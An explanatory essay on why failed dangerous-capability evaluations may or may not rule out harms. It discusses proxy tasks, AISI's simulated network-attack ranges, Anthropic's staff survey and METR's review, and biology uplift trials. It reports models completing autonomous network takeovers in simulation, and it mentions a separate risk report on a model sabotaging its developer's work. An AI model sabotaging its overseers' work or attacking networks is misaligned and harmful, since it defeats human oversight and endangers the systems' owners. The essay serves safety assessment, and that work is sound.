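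Developers can't test most serious harms directly, so they need proxy tasks. Failure on a proxy task rules out the harm only if causing the harm requires the model to do that task. If users could do the failed part themselves, or hire somebody to do it, the model could still help them cause the harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on abilities and safety that came with the model, describes a proxy that fits the target fairly well. Anthropic tested whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, partly by using scaled-down versions of projects its researchers had worked on. A model that couldn't do most of these would not meet expectations for the job, so Anthropic treated any score below 0.6 as ruling the capability out. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, slightly above the threshold, so the test did not rule the capability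 out.

How good the elicitation has to be depends on who will use the model. Redwood compares a red team of 100 full-time contractors with lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. Such a team can't match everyone who experiments with AI models in public. But when those people publish a better harness or training method, the red team can adopt it and rerun the tests. This works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to a worrying result. Once someone has stolen or published the weights, retesting may still reveal a danger, but nobody can withdraw the model.

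Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can set upper bounds in general, but they accept a version of this argument for misuse, provided the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers might have this advantage if they can use a version of the model without safety training, or if they are allowed to train it further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers could outdo a national government, and they think current evaluations very probably miss important dangers.

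The margin may have to be large. In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that making it 300 times faster would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model's best result was 190 times faster with the company's standard harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one. A developer who had seen only the first result could have wrongly concluded that 40-hour work of this kind was beyond the model.

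### Why harder tests reassure less

In 2024, the researcher Luca Righetti described how tests for dangerous capabilities tend to develop. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer starts with a biology quiz, and when the model passes, critics reply that anyone could look up the answers. Experts then write questions that a search engine can't answer, and later tests check whether the model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Each time the model passes, somebody can reasonably say that the real task is harder.

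Righetti argues that if a model fails these tests, it is probably safe, but if it passes, we still don't know whether it is dangerous. This is because the tests cover necessary parts of a dangerous task, and a model may be able to do one part but none of the others.

Making the test harder reverses the pattern. Suppose we think, before any testing, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. On an easy test, 99% of dangerous models would pass, but so would 60% of harmless ones. On a very hard test, only 30% of dangerous models would pass, along with 1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they give the following results:

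| Test | Chance that the model is dangerous if it fails | Chance if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6% | 29% |
| Very hard | 15% | 88% |

Failing the easy test almost rules out that a model is dangerous, but failing the hard test lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to 15%, because most dangerous models would fail it too.

Righetti wanted developers to agree in advance on a test hard enough that a pass would justify costly precautions. His ideal was a large trial in which beginners tried to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. If the group with the mentor did much better, the result would be difficult to dismiss. If both groups failed, the result would be much weaker evidence, because the beginners might have lacked manual skill and the same model might still help a trained biologist.

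Anthropic makes a similar distinction between rule-out and rule-in evaluations. Most of its tests for dangerous capabilities are rule-out tests, and when a model passes one, the company concludes only that this test can no longer rule the capability out. Rule-in tests have a higher bar and require consistent success. To rule a capability out, a developer needs a task so easy that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass it. A hard set such as Humanity's Last Exam is therefore a poor choice, however low the scores are.

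### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for two Anthropic models, which each made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished three times.

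Before Mythos Preview, the Opus 4.6 result supported a fairly modest upper bound. Ten failures put the 95% upper limit on its chance of finishing at 26% per attempt with that harness and budget. The result also gave a lower bound, since the model could get halfway through such an attack by itself. If AISI had reported only whether each attempt finished, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't take the first step.

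The failure was also some evidence about better-protected networks. AISI's simulation has no defenders, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. A model that can't take over this network would presumably do no better against a similar one with active defences, so the simulation is a reasonable test for ruling out the ability to take over such a defended network.

The result did not show what Opus 4.6 would do with more computation, because the models were still making progress as the budget approached 100 million tokens. It also did not show how far a skilled attacker could get by using the model for most steps and doing the rest by hand, or whether the model could carry out attacks that need fewer steps than a full takeover. The result also placed no limit on the next model, Mythos Preview, which soon did better.

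Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is more capable from completions alone. If both models were equally likely to finish, and three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The six-step gap between their averages is better evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable.

The three successes are limited evidence of danger. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulation no longer worked as a rule-out test for Mythos Preview, but it could not show that the model can attack protected systems either.

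Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves technology that controls physical equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer systems. Failure at one stage of a multi-stage task limits performance on the whole task, but it is no evidence about stages the model never reached.

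That limit didn't last long either. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Anyone ruling out a capability therefore has to specify which version was tested, since one model name may cover several.

AISI caps the budget for its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. The cap makes results comparable across years, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Capped scores are useful for measuring progress, but a developer shouldn't use them to rule out success by an attacker with a larger budget.

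### From failed benchmarks to a survey of 16 people

For several years, developers relied on low scores more loosely. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, told the AI news site Transformer that companies had implicitly used low scores to justify releasing models. If a model did poorly on a biology quiz, it seemed unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI used GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, in judging biological capabilities.

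By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its automated tests, because Opus 4.6 had passed nearly all the ones meant to rule out an automated entry-level researcher. The model narrowly failed a test for a lower threshold, which used 45 SWE-bench Verified problems that would take an engineer more than an hour. It solved 21.24 of them on average, and the cutoff was half, or 22.5. This failure is weak evidence of a limit because OpenAI's auditors found many flawed problems in the benchmark. Anthropic had selected tasks it considered valid, but if just three were impossible, 21.24 would be more than half of the remaining 42.

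For the higher threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. They judged whether three months of improvements to the harness and tools would probably be enough for Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reports that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

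METR examined this reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The survey's most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people could all give that answer while believing the chance is 40%, which would be far too high to call the risk very low. The survey's title and wording also revealed that Anthropic was trying to rule the capability out, and its staff followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short.

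METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because its own experiments on programmers' productivity found such judgements unreliable. And it objects to using full replacement of a researcher as the target. A model that carried out all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the research direction could speed up AI development enough to be dangerous. The median respondent in Anthropic's survey already estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%.

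Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of other evidence. This included its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a whole field of research. Anthropic also took a preliminary look at how its staff used the model, and found many real tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Those failures are stronger evidence than the survey, because a replacement for a researcher has to be able to do routine work.

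For biological weapons, Anthropic used uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. In one, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology spent up to 20 hours on an unfamiliar design problem. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the expert graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

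In another trial, experts wrote a detailed laboratory plan, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would no longer rule the capability out. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the company concluded that the model remained below its capability threshold. Anthropic had lowered the cutoff from 4.5 after consulting experts. The verdict would have been the same under either cutoff, but the lower one makes the test harder to pass, so a future model's failure to pass will be less reassuring. The trial is also an imprecise way to compare models. People using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but they had four days instead of three.

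Anthropic's later decisions in 2026 relied more on staff's daily use of the models and on comparisons between models. Anthropic (2026) described Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. The company still judged that the model couldn't replace researchers, mainly because of what staff had seen while using it, but was less confident in this judgement than it had been for any earlier model. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a new company policy that puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk.

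Anthropic also began measuring whether its models were improving faster than before. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, another page of that summary, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model marked the start of the newer trend. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, so this measure is also limited by the shortage of difficult tests, which it was partly meant to get around.

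Comparison with a stronger model can be enough to rule out a capability in a weaker one. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic (2026) ruled out automated AI research for Claude Sonnet 5 because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This argument is sensible if the stronger model is below the threshold and the weaker one has no special strength that the tests missed. But the comparison adds no independent evidence about the stronger model, so any mistake in assessing that model carries over to the weaker one.

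Comparisons can't settle whether the most capable model lacks a capability. In *claude fable 5*, a copy of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Opus 5 had research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5 but was "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

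### Did benchmarks ever give an upper bound?

Chan, writing in 2026 for himself rather than for METR, argues that fixed benchmarks used to provide usable upper bounds on capability but are ceasing to do so. In early 2025, many long tasks were still beyond every AI system, so testers could use a score to show that a model fell short. By early 2026, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks.

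Chan expects the longer tasks needed to set an upper limit on models' abilities again to become more and more expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which he estimates could easily cost over a million dollars by itself. Models may also improve so quickly that they pass a benchmark before its builders finish it. If progress continues at the current rate, he thinks it likely that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

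Barnett and Thiergart's position implies that failed tests never set a real upper bound on what a model can do. They point out that a model that fails every part of a dangerous task might still learn the missing skills from material in its prompt, so even failure on a necessary part may not be permanent.

Both views are right, but about different kinds of bound. No benchmark has ever covered every way of using a model. But when a model failed routine steps by a wide margin, developers had good reason to think that amateurs wouldn't get it to complete the whole task. That practical bound rested on a judgement about the margin, which could be wrong, as it would have been for anyone who trusted GPT-4 Turbo's 5% on buffer overflows. Chan's argument is persuasive because the margins have been shrinking. The gap between a score of 0.6124 and a cutoff of 0.6 is too small to allow for a better harness.

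Unsolved problems are useful for finding out what the best models can newly do, and some people suggest moving to them because models can't have memorised the answers. But they are among the hardest tests available, so they are among the worst for ruling out a capability. GPT-6 Astra's failure on most of the Erdős conjectures gives no reason to think it can't attack a computer network.

The alternatives to benchmarks also have practical limits. Uplift trials come closer to the real danger because they test people working with models, but a thorough trial can take months, and developers may have released a stronger model by then. Expert judgement is faster, but outsiders have reason to distrust a company's survey of its own employees. METR recommends larger samples and finer answer options, which would help but would not remove the company's interest in the result.

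Outside assessment reduces that conflict of interest without eliminating it. Anthropic gave METR confidential material for its review and requested no redactions, but could have vetoed publication. METR completed the review on 27 April, about eleven weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Nearly three weeks before METR finished, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which METR's conclusion did not cover.

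Even perfect tests would eventually stop being reassuring, because they can't rule out a capability that a model has. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in the Transformer article, written around the start of 2025, that inability arguments would fail within about a year. Anthropic still made one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though it called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work and the safeguards against it, so that its safety case would not depend entirely on what Opus 4.6 couldn't do.
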